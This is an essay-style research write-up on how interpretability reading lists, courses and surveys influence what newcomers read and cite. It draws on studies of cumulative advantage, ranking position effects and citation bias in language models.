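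The September 2025 guide improves further by telling newcomers to treat every result as false until someone has shown otherwise, and it warns that many papers are misleading or wrong. It recommends *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as a literature review but cautions against deferring to it, since opinionated researchers wrote their own sections. One suggested first project is to replicate a well-known paper on truth probes with a newer model and try to break the result. Nanda also advises spending no more than a month on the basics, reading at least one paper in full, and getting summaries of most others from a chatbot.

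For an overview of the literature, though, the guide still linked to the mid-2024 list, labelled with its date. A beginner who followed the link would read that SAEs were among the most promising tools in the field. The warning about fads came much later in the guide, after the section on practice projects, because Nanda didn't want people to worry about novelty while they were learning. Fleck described the same order, in which learners get the confident version first and reach the doubts only if they get far enough.

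### Coding exercises gain new material and keep the old

Exercises may fall behind opinions because they take longer to produce. Nanda can move a paper to another section of his reading list in a minute. For a new exercise set, *How ARENA course material gets made* describes replicating a paper's core results over "one very intense weekend", then breaking the code into steps, adding explanations, and thinking through where a student would get stuck.

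ARENA has revised its material more often than Nanda has revised the list. Its exercises on superposition and SAEs have been revised several times. The December update to *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* fixed problems with the first version and rewrote one section, and an October 2024 update greatly expanded the exercises. In February 2026, ARENA's creator, Callum McDougall, announced eight more exercise sets in *New ARENA material*, on topics such as linear probes, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another on a particular prompt) and models that reason in writing. He also split the SAE chapter in two.

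ARENA seems to rarely remove material. Its criteria say that a topic should be "a currently active area of research", unless it lays groundwork. Yet Kaieda's list from August 2026 includes full sets on IOI and on grokking, eleven months after Nanda described both lines of work as past fads. Three of the twelve sets have SAEs in their titles. ARENA evidently applies the criterion when someone writes a set, but not afterwards. It's hard to know how much this matters. Kaieda reports that a note in ARENA's code repository lists everything after the first two interpretability sets as optional, but suspects that the note is out of date. IOI may also still be a good exercise, since students can learn activation patching from it whether or not anyone should publish another paper like it.

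Unlike reading lists, exercises let students see the result for themselves. Kaieda describes reproducing a well-known finding from *Toy Models*, in which a network with more features than dimensions arranges them in a regular pentagon. Such reproductions add less evidence for the original claim than the number of students might suggest, because *How ARENA course material gets made* advises exercise writers to reuse existing code wherever possible.

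Students learn more about the methods' weaknesses when they depart from the instructions. Kaieda's planned articles include an experiment in which two tools for judging whether an attention head matters gave opposite results, and another in which an SAE reproduced its input perfectly but its features weren't readable. Kaieda found both by going a step beyond the ARENA exercises with help from a coding assistant. Kaieda is only one enthusiastic learner, though, and the articles weren't out yet. McDougall has tried to build some of this into the course. In one of the 2026 sets, students work out why a steering experiment failed, and in another they check whether apparently malicious behaviour has a more mundane explanation, such as the model being confused.

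### Surveys pass on a framework along with the findings

Surveys cite hundreds of papers, so they influence beginners more by how they organise the subject than by which papers they include.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers a "Beginner's Roadmap" with workflows for new doctoral students. It divides the field into the study of features, circuits and universality, following *Zoom In*, which presented these as three claims about neural networks that might turn out to be false. Nanda told readers of the 2022 list to treat the claims as a starting point and wrote that "These are definitely not obviously true claims!" Rai and colleagues call them the field's three "fundamental objects of study". They do present universality as an open question. This matters because many of the best-known studies used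 only toy or small models, so if circuits differ from model to model, researchers will have to start again each time. But a student who learns the subject under these headings may not notice that it was once also an open question whether networks divide neatly into features and circuits.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise takes its description of the transformer largely from *A Mathematical Framework*, in which each attention head reads from and writes to a shared stream of information. This description is mathematics rather than a contested finding, and it makes the later material much easier to follow. The survey also repeats a lesson from the attention debate, that attention weights alone are a poor measure of how much each word contributes because they ignore the size of the vectors being weighted. It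 ends with an overview of what the abstract calls "the known internal mechanisms" of these models, though "known" is a strong word for results that vary widely in how well they have been tested.

The primer has become something of an official reference. Nanda's 2025 guide suggests that beginners give it to a chatbot, explain each technique in their own words, and ask for criticism until they get everything right. A course at Northeastern University makes it required reading to establish a shared vocabulary. The course also requires the original 2020 post on the logit lens but lists a later, more accurate version of the method as supplementary, so a student who does only the required reading will learn the older version and may not get to the improved one.

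The goals a survey sets out can also become outdated. The 2024 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the field's goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. By September 2025, Nanda considered that goal basically doomed and was recommending research that uses partial understanding for practical ends. Other researchers still pursue the original goal, but a student who reads only the survey won't know about the disagreement.

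The survey by Sharkey and colleagues differs from the others because it is about open problems, so it has to explain what doesn't work yet. Journal publication also gave it a standing that blog posts lack. But its authors include insiders such as Nanda, David Bau (who co-wrote the ROME paper) and Arthur Conmy (who co-wrote the IOI paper). They know the weaknesses of the work better than almost anyone, but they also influence which weaknesses count as interesting.

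### Where the corrections come from

BlueDot Impact has changed its readings more completely than anyone else. In 2023 ROME was a core reading, and its annotation said that it showed how interpretability "may directly help with elements of alignment" but mentioned no objections. A later version made ROME optional and added *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* as a core reading. The 2026 version, *Unit 4*, contains none of the ten early papers, even as optional reading. One of the four core resources in its first half is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The second half covers probes, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and audits of models with hidden objectives.

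The course assigns criticism of interpretability, but most of it concerns whether the field will make AI safer rather than whether particular findings are correct. A student could finish the unit sceptical of the whole field but unable to name a flaw in ROME or the induction heads report. In the earlier version, students could learn how specific claims fail from two optional readings, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and causal scrubbing. The current version drops both, along with the papers they would have helped students judge.

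At MIT, the student group MAIA has made similar choices. *Week 6* of its 2026 course lists *Toy Models* and the two monosemanticity papers under "Further Readings". By the end of the week, students should be able to make the strongest case both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Most of the readings are recent, but the course still depends on the same few organisations. Anthropic researchers wrote 13 of the 23 recommended and further readings, counting one study that appears both as a summary and as a full paper.

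Courses can also depend on the same few people for doubts about interpretability. MAIA closes the week with Nanda's essay arguing that interpretability won't reliably catch deceptive AI. BlueDot Impact lists the same essay as optional and an interview with Nanda as a core resource. The *AI Interpretability* syllabus follows its week on *Zoom In* with Nanda's essay on pragmatic research. So when Nanda lost confidence in ambitious reverse engineering, students on several courses heard about it within months. The news would probably have spread more slowly if dozens of people in the field had written equally influential guides.

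This makes it hard to say whether these materials narrow what people read or spread corrections, because both effects have the same cause. Newcomers depend on a small number of guides whose authors follow each other's work, so a correction reaches them quickly if one of these authors accepts it, but doesn't reach them through the guides if none of these authors has read it. For example, in the note on papers to add to the 2022 list, Nanda put causal mediation analysis, the older source of activation patching, in the lowest tier, and it isn't in the 2024 version.

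Readers can sometimes fill the gap. Nanda had described his grokking paper as the most rigorous work of its kind, and perhaps the only rigorous one. When a commenter suggested three other papers, he changed the wording to "one of the most" and linked to the comment, explaining that he hadn't read the three closely enough to recommend them. The change took almost no effort, whereas a journal article would have needed a formal correction. But readers had to go through the comment to find the other papers, one click more than they needed to reach Nanda's own.

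Some popular writing now covers later, less favorable results. BlueDot Impact's later *Unit 6* had a core reading on SAEs from the blog Astral Codex Ten, written when they looked like a breakthrough. In 2026 the blog published an explainer, *The Story So Far*, which reports that attempts to use such methods for practical work like lie detection "generally failed to outperform simpler methods". The 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's unit still lists the earlier post, but as an optional reading.

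About a year and a half after publishing the 2024 list, Nanda wrote in a comment that it "direly needs an update" because the field had advanced and his own views had changed, but that he had been too busy to write one. He estimated that the list had taken five to ten hours to write and was pleased with how many people it had helped.

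## How does an early lead in citations sustain itself?

A paper on a popular reading list gets readers that an equally good unlisted paper doesn't. Some of those readers cite it in their own papers, where other people find it. So even after a list goes out of date, as Nanda's has, the papers on it may keep gaining citations faster than the ones it left out. Sociologists call this process, in which attention brings more attention, cumulative advantage.

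Simple arithmetic shows that such a process can turn an accident into a large and lasting lead. It's much harder to show that this happened to any particular paper, because good papers also tend to gain an early lead and keep it.

### The Matthew effect

The best-known account is the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened mainly when scientists of unequal reputation wrote a paper together or independently made the same discovery. One physicist remembered being irritated as a young man when famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and suspected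 that he was now getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found this testimony fairly convincing because the laureates had benefited from the effect and had no grievance.

The laureates saw a problem of fairness, but Merton was also interested in what happens to the ideas. Scientists in the 1960s already had far more to read than they could manage. A chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. One obvious way to choose was by the author's name, which accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of articles in a study by the American Psychological Association. Merton thought this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people expect a famous scientist's paper to be important, read it with special care, and so get more out of it.

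Merton didn't think this was always bad. Good work by well-known people spreads quickly, and a famous scientist can draw attention to ideas that others have published piecemeal. The harm comes when people rely on an author's reputation instead of judging the work. A committee of the British Association once turned down a paper that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it. Merton admitted that hardly anything was known about how often this happens.

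Reading lists are another way to choose, and they sometimes rely on reputation too, as Nanda's catch-all entry for Chris Olah's work did.

### Price's rule

Eight years later, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Price's model, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to *n* + *k*, where *n* is the number of citations it already has and *k* is a constant. Without the constant, a new paper could never get its first citation. Price set *k* at about 1, which amounts to counting publication as a paper's first citation. A paper with nine citations is then ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none.

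If new papers keep arriving, the proportions of papers with no citations, one citation, two citations and so on eventually settle down. With *k* = 1, the fraction of papers with exactly *n* citations is

f(n) = (m + 1) B(n + 1, m + 2),

where 1/*m* is the average number of citations per paper and B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. For large *n* this is close to a power law, in which the fraction falls in proportion to 1/n^(m+2).

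If papers average one citation each (*m* = 1), the formula becomes 4/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)). Two thirds of papers then have no citations, about 1.5% have ten or more, and about one in 5,000 has at least 100. If authors in the same growing literature picked their references at random instead, half the papers would have no citations, about one in 1,000 would reach ten, and effectively none would reach 100. Price's rule therefore gives a few papers very many citations, even though no paper in the model is better than any other.

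Price compared the predictions with real citation indexes. For a one-year index, he expected the exponent of the power law to be about 3, and the data for 1.9 million papers from 1967 gave 3.2. The fit was worse for a three-month index, where he expected about 6 and found 5.3 in a small hand count. This is decent agreement for such a simple model, but other processes can produce a similar curve, including one in which a few papers are much better than the rest.

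Price also noticed that the process was too slow to get a paper started. By his estimate, each citation led to only about 0.07 new ones a year, so a paper needed about 14 before it could expect one more annually. The most-cited paper of the time, by Lowry and colleagues, had collected 29,655 between 1961 and 1972. Price wrote that at his estimated rate, "it would take far too long for Lowry to become Lowry!" He concluded that other scientists judge a paper soon after it appears and give it a first burst of citations, which probably determines its later history in most cases. He took the size of this burst as a measure of quality.

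So even in Price's account, cumulative advantage mostly amplifies a judgment people have already made, which makes the first year or two important. If a well-known list recommends a paper during that time, some of the early burst of citations will come from the list, and the size of the burst will no longer reflect only what readers thought of the paper.

### Two equally good papers

A small example shows how much can depend on early citations. Suppose papers A and B make the same point equally well, and each has one citation. Every later author who needs a reference for the point cites one of them, with probability proportional to its current citation count (so the constant *k* is zero). Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

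At 1–1, the next citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If A gets it, A leads 2–1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the one after. After these two citations, the totals are equally likely to be 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3. Every possible split remains equally likely however many citations follow. In the long run, A's share settles at some value between 0 and 1, and no value is more likely than any other.

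So half the time, when A's share is below a quarter or above three quarters, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other. In about 18% of cases the ratio is at least ten to one. A later reader would probably assume that the more cited paper was better.

Now suppose that a reading list gives A an early lead of three citations to one. A finishes ahead with probability 0.875, and has at least three times B's total with probability 0.58. The same two-citation lead matters much less if it comes late. If both papers already have 50 citations and the list adds two to A's count, A's probability of finishing ahead is only about 0.58.

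The constant *k* represents citations that a paper gets regardless of its count, for example from people who find it by searching for the topic. If *k* is 10 instead of zero, the chance that one of two papers that start with equal counts ends up with three times the other's total falls from 50% to about 1%. So a field where people search widely should have fewer papers that become classics by chance than one where people mostly follow each other's references.

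An early lead in citations can sustain itself even if nobody prefers papers for being highly cited. *Learning and the structure of citation networks* argues that the apparent preference in Price's model arises because scientists read well-known papers and cite what they have read. Even a student who judges every paper on its merits can add to a lead, because they only judge the papers they come across.

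### Eight versions of the same music chart

Nobody can rerun the history of a literature to see whether a different paper would have led in citations. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running a small music market many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants who chose to listen to a song had to rate it and could then download it.

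Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. According to their supplementary material, they ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the group that saw only names. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the names-only group.

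In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently, and the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. In the second experiment, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most popular song at the top, which is closer to a ranked reading list. Both inequality and unpredictability increased. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

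This is good evidence that seeing other people's choices can change which items succeed. The two runs are harder to compare because their participants differed as well as their layout (36% were female in the first run and 74% in the second). Researchers who build on a paper also have more reason to check its quality than people picking a free song, which takes a few minutes and commits them to nothing. But researchers may also be more reluctant to cite a paper their reviewers have never heard of.

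### Does the better paper win in the end?

Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that a worse option usually loses its early lead. It can keep the lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse option if left to themselves, but 95% of early choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, about 55% of them will choose it. That lowers its overall share, so the next group feels less pressure to choose it, and its share keeps falling until the better option leads.

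Van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies in which an inferior option had a head start, and found the better one gaining in all of them. One was the music market, including a later version, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), which swapped songs' download counts. The swap weakened the link between songs' appeal and popularity, but in van de Rijt's reanalysis the better songs were still recovering when the trials ended. Salganik and colleagues had thought more participants probably would not have changed their 2006 results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually took the lead in every trial.

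The urn is exactly at the boundary of van de Rijt's condition, since each paper's chance of the next citation equals its share of past citations. Even a slight but lasting difference in quality is therefore enough to decide which paper leads in the long run. Fitness models include this difference by multiplying each paper's citation count by a number called its fitness. When two papers have equal counts, one with twice the fitness is twice as likely to get the next citation. As van de Rijt notes, such models, including one that Wang, Song and Barabási published in 2013, predict that papers' ranks will closely follow their quality in the long run.

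But a better paper can take a very long time to catch up. Suppose it starts with one citation and the worse paper starts with three, and the better paper's fitness is *r* times as high. Ignoring luck, they draw level when each has 3^(r/(r−1)) citations.

| Fitness advantage of the better paper | Citations each has when they draw level |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 27 |
| 25% | 243 |
| 10% | about 177,000 |

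A clearly better paper quickly catches up with an early leader in citations, but one that is 10% better never does in practice. So a field can be good at discarding weak work and still let chance decide which of several good papers becomes the standard reference. Discarding weak work matters more for judging whether results deserve their standing, but it depends on readers being able to recognise which work is weak.

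Whether a better paper catches up also depends on whether readers can see it. Van de Rijt limits the argument to settings where unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones, and names media attention and limited shelf space as things that would change this. A short reading list works like limited shelf space. Everyone in the music market could see all 48 songs, but a newcomer working through ten recommended papers doesn't see an eleventh with a better method, so they can't help it catch up.

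### Large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, across 241 subjects in the Web of Science database. They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7% and the least-cited half received just over 20%.

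The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured how similar the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers was from one year to the next, with 1 meaning no change. Their estimate was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

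Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, and that authors cite the famous ones to help them do this. Meanwhile, so many new ideas compete for attention that few have time to spread. Their data support this. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1% by citations typically took nine years to get there, which fits a gradual build-up of citations. In fields with 100,000 papers a year, it took less than a year. So in large fields, cumulative advantage seems to keep the top papers at the top, but new papers rarely join them unless they take off at once, which would make early publicity even more valuable.

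These are correlations, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes. Fields get older as they grow, and an older field may have a more stable list of classics for good reasons. In the supplementary information, they compare each subject with itself over time and adjust for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the year-to-year correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The headline figures imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so most of that rise probably comes from something other than size.

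Chu and Evans also checked whether researchers keep the citing habits of the period when they started. In electrical engineering, the field's current size had 16 to 30 times as much effect on how often researchers cited the top papers as its size when they entered. As the field grew, experienced researchers and newcomers both cited those papers more. If this is true in other fields, how crowded a field is now may affect researchers' citations more than what they learned first, although Chu and Evans had no data on what anyone had been taught.

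AI research has grown at this kind of speed, with submissions to ICLR rising from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025 (Huang, 2026, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*). But the Web of Science treats artificial intelligence as one subject, and interpretability is a small part of it. If interpretability researchers mostly read each other's work, their field may behave more like the small ones, where the ranking of top papers changes a lot from year to year.

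### Well-connected authors at AI conferences

Merton's point about famous names has a modern counterpart in machine learning. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They built a network linking co-authors and calculated how central each author was. By one measure, an author is central if only a few co-author links separate them from everyone else. They used only collaborations that predated each paper, so its later citations couldn't have made its authors more central.

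Papers by central authors tended to be cited more. The correlation between centrality over the previous eight years and a paper's citation rank among papers of the same year was about 0.38. But central authors might work on more popular topics or write better papers, so Jie and colleagues also trained a language model to predict citation rank from the title, abstract, venue and year. They put its predictions into a statistical model, along with details such as the number of authors. Adding centrality then raised the share of variation accounted for only from 60.5% to 60.8%. When they predicted citations for papers held back for testing, adding centrality reduced the error by 2.4 to 4.8%.

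"Beyond Content" claims in its subtitle that centrality "drives" citation disparities, which is too strong for a result like this. The effect could be larger than 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, since the regression appears to include papers that the language model had trained on, which would exaggerate how much the text can predict. Well-connected authors may also have made their topics popular, in which case adjusting for topic removes part of their influence. But the effect of centrality could also be smaller, because an abstract doesn't show how careful the experiments were. If central authors run better experiments, part of the measured effect is due to the quality of their work.

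### Why citation counts can't separate luck from merit

The last problem affects any study that relies on citation records, including those of interpretability papers. The example with two papers shows how serious it is. Suppose there is no cumulative advantage and authors ignore citation counts. Each author who needs a reference chooses paper A with a fixed probability *p*, which represents its appeal, and paper B otherwise. The value of *p* varies between pairs of papers, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

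Suppose A gets the next two citations and B gets the third. In this world, the probability of that sequence is the average of *p*²(1 − *p*) over all values of *p*, which is 1/12. In the urn, where the papers are equally good and only their counts matter, it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. Every other sequence, however long, also has the same probability in both worlds. Someone with complete citation records for a million such pairs therefore couldn't tell whether the more-cited papers were better or had just been lucky.

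Early citations predict later ones in both worlds, so finding this pattern doesn't favor either. An independent measure of quality would help, but peer review doesn't easily provide one. In an experiment at NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 25.9% of them. Huang compared reviewers' scores at ICLR with a measure of how far papers later redirected research, and found essentially no relationship. But that measure is itself based on citations, so reviewers may be missing important papers, or citations may reflect something other than what reviewers look for.

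Merton proposed looking at cases where scientists of unequal standing made the same discovery, because a difference in citations could then hardly be due to the discovery itself. Activation patching is an imperfect example. Many people learned the technique from the ROME paper rather than from the 2020 papers that used it earlier, but the ROME paper also introduced a way to edit facts, which was a good reason to cite it. Pairs of papers that make the same contribution are rare, and a more direct test is to promote randomly chosen papers and see whether they gain more citations than the others.

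## Does appearing on a list or in a review change what gets cited?

Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran an experiment of this kind in chemistry, described in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They paid PhD students to write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, posted a random half of them in January 2015, and held the rest back for comparison. The articles cited two or three scientific papers each on average, so posting a random half also promoted a random selection of the cited papers.

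### When chance picks the papers

The posted articles changed how chemists wrote, but only slightly. Thompson and Hanley compared the wording of all 43 articles with that of journal papers from before and after the upload. Later papers became a little more like the posted articles and a little less like the unposted ones, a difference of about one in every 830 meaningful words. The shift appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but not clearly in methods sections. The lack of a clear shift in methods may only reflect timing, since the study covered papers published three to nine months after the upload, and most of those chemists would have planned their experiments earlier.

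The effect on citations is much less certain. Papers referenced in the posted articles received about 21% more citations than papers referenced in the unposted ones. But the comparison covered only 107 papers, and the standard error was larger than the estimate, so the data are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer citations to nearly twice as many. Thompson and Hanley also found that page views helped a paper more if it already had many citations, which looks like cumulative advantage. Page views weren't randomly assigned, though, because some topics attract more readers and Wikipedia's editors merged some of the articles into existing pages.

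Thompson and Hanley put a second round, with 45 econometrics articles, in an appendix because they judged that too few people had seen those pages for any effect to show. The chemistry pages had drawn more than thirty times as many views. The reason is fair, but the main result therefore comes from only about twenty posted articles.

More readers don't always lead to more citations. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) describe a trial in which Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen journal articles free to read. People downloaded those articles more than the others, but a year later they hadn't cited them any more often.

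Haque and Ginsparg's own study covers many more papers and a longer period. Physicists find out about new work from daily lists on arXiv, the preprint server, which show papers roughly in the order they were submitted. In 2002–2004 the astrophysics list had about 30 papers a day with full abstracts, so readers had to scroll to get past the second one. A paper kept its position for only one day, and the archive didn't record it. Yet when Haque and Ginsparg counted citations at least three and a half years later, papers that had been at the top had far more than papers lower down.

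Some authors timed their submissions to reach the top of the list. Papers submitted just after the 16:00 deadline opened the next day's list, and in astrophysics five times as many papers arrived in the first ten minutes as in any ten minutes outside the first half hour. These authors presumably did this for papers they thought were good, so Haque and Ginsparg looked separately at papers that were submitted later in the day and reached the top by accident.

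| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by accident | Early downloads, papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +46% |

The figures compare median citation counts with those of papers lower on the list. Only 147 astrophysics papers reached first place by accident, but the result doesn't depend on them alone. Papers that reached the top three by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produced a few early citations, which then attracted more, much as in the urn example.

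A paper could reach the top by accident only when few authors had raced for it, and those days may have differed in other ways, so accidental placement isn't quite random assignment. A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found that papers near the end of the two physics lists also gained readers and citations, almost as much as those near the top. This supports the idea that position matters, because few authors would aim for the end. But in one of the two fields, last-place papers did even better if their authors had submitted them shortly before the deadline. So submission time apparently reflects something about a paper even when its author isn't trying to be first, and that could explain some of the accidental advantage. I still expect most of the advantage to come from position, since downloads rose too and the same pattern appeared in three fields.

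### When someone chooses the papers

Papers on a reading list may gain citations because the list publicizes them, or because the person who compiled it chose papers that would have done well anyway. A newspaper strike separated these two effects. Haque and Ginsparg describe a 1991 study in which Phillips and colleagues found that research articles gained citations after a newspaper covered them. During the strike, staff kept preparing stories that never reached readers, and the articles in those stories showed no such gain. Journalists had chosen both groups of articles, so the difference suggests that the gain came from publicity rather than from the journalists' skill at picking good research.

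AK and Aran Komatsuzaki share new machine learning preprints with large audiences on X, usually within a week of release. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) paired thousands of these papers with unshared ones from the same year and venue, on similar topics and by similarly prominent authors. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

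The two may just be good at spotting papers that people will cite. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They then used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, which shrank the estimated effect but left it above zero. But only 939 of 7,222 pairs had scores, and Huang's ICLR results suggest that reviewers' scores are poor predictors of later influence. A paper with a striking demo or a famous lab behind it could get average scores and still be cited often, and the matching didn't account for authors' institutions.

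Weissburg and colleagues also cite two randomised trials, by Tonia and colleagues and by Branch and colleagues, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Those trials were in fields that use X less, and the accounts had fewer followers, so they don't rule out an effect in machine learning. But they are a reason to think sharing accounts for less than the whole gap. In the arXiv data for astrophysics, the advantage of being listed first fell by about half when Haque and Ginsparg excluded authors who had aimed for that position.

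Review articles, by contrast, seem to reduce citations to most of the papers they cover. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) analysed 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016 to see what happened after an article appeared in a survey in one of the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to write them. Their baseline estimate was that a first review reduced a paper's citations from other articles by about 11% in every later year. The effect varied greatly by type of paper, and the median reviewed paper lost nearly 40% per review. About 30% of reviewed papers gained citations, and roughly an eighth of those more than doubled them.

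McMahan and McFarland attribute this to authors citing the review instead of the papers in it. They also examined which papers authors cite together. Before a review, a topic usually consists of several small clusters of related papers. Afterwards, attention moves to the review and to a few papers that connect the clusters, which often hadn't been central to any of them. When McMahan and McFarland compared about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, the shift remained, though the clusters loosened only a third as much as in the comparison with ordinary articles.

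Experts might also tend to review a topic just as interest in it peaks, so its papers would have lost citations anyway. McMahan and McFarland modelled each paper's rise and decline and adjusted for how often authors cited it alongside reviewed work, but this can't fully replace random assignment. But they counted only Annual Reviews articles as reviews, so the comparison group included many papers that had appeared in other reviews, which probably made the effect look smaller.

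Surveys and reading lists may therefore affect interpretability papers differently. Someone who needs a general reference for sparse autoencoders can cite the survey by Sharkey and colleagues instead of the papers it discusses. Few authors would cite a list of links, so someone who finds a paper through Nanda's list would cite the paper itself. Scientists likewise read Wikipedia but hardly ever cite it.

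### Reading lists made by language models

Newcomers increasingly get reading suggestions from chatbots. In his 2025 guide, Nanda tells learners to use one as a search engine for the literature, and links to a folder of files they can load into it, which contain selected papers and other material. Learners who don't know which file they need can use a default one.

Without such material, models tend to suggest papers that are already well known. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, asked GPT-4 to suggest references for AI conference papers published after its training data ended, with no search tool. Its suggestions resembled the human authors' choices but were skewed further towards highly cited work. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific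 Literature and Citation Practices?*, extended the comparison to GPT-4o and many scientific fields. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), models also disproportionately suggest papers with short titles and papers from prestigious venues, although biases by gender, ethnicity and country are weaker than in human citations, or even slightly corrected.

This would be hard to notice in a single bibliography. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared GPT-4o's references for 10,000 papers with the real ones. The two sets formed very similar citation networks but differed in the content of their titles and abstracts.

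The most detailed evidence comes from NLP, where much of the older interpretability research appeared. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed about 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 papers at the main 2025 conferences. Six models then wrote each missing sentence and supplied its references, given the paper's title, the section heading, the neighboring sentences and the number of works to cite. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose, depending on the model. Newer models weren't obviously better, since DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio and GPT-5.1 the second highest.

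Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Liu and colleagues used papers released after the models' training ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers. But the training data therefore also lacked the newest work, which human authors do cite and which has had little time to gather citations. This may also help explain why Liu and colleagues found that models cite older papers than humans do, while the earlier experiments found that they favour recent ones.

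Liu and colleagues also sorted the sentences by whether they supported the cited work, contrasted with it or just mentioned it. Another language model did the sorting and agreed moderately well with human annotators. About 19% of the human sentences were contrasting, compared with 11 to 17% of the models'. Where a human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models also wrote one only 35 to 51% of the time, and wrote a supporting one 13 to 31% of the time. They rarely wrote a contrasting sentence where the human had written a supporting one.

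The models' preference for popular work matters for contested results. It was strongest for contrasting citations, where human authors cited newer and less cited papers than they did for supporting ones. A paper that refutes a well-known claim is usually newer and less cited than the paper that made it, so a learner who asks a model about a famous interpretability result could easily get the result without the objection. However, the models also cited people further from the authors' circle of collaborators, which might help a learner whose other guides come mostly from one group.

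Giving a model the papers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from random sets of 30 papers, drawn from a pool of 120 real ones, so they didn't need to recall papers from memory. Every model concentrated its citations on some papers far more than chance would predict, and kept ignoring others despite dozens of opportunities to cite them. Human experts who worked through 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable pattern. Someone who loads Nanda's files into a chatbot therefore gets the chatbot's selection from an already selective set, and might never hear about some of the papers in it.

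In all these experiments, the models relied on memory or on papers that researchers gave them. A tool that searches the web can find a critique from last week, which should reduce the bias towards older work. But its suggestions will also depend on how the search engine ranks papers, and many academic search engines take citations into account.

### Could anyone measure the effect of Nanda's list?

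No published study seems to have measured whether appearing on an interpretability reading list changes how often a paper is cited. The two versions of Nanda's list could be used to measure this because their dates are known. A researcher could match each listed paper with an unlisted one that has the same age, topic and format, authors with similar standing, and a similar rate of citation growth before the listing. They could then compare the two groups' citations before and after each version came out, in October 2022 and mid-2024.

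Citations to the whole field were rising, so the comparison should use growth and not totals. If *B* is a group's average monthly citations before the list and *A* the average afterwards, then

effect = (A_listed / B_listed) ÷ (A_unlisted / B_unlisted) − 1.

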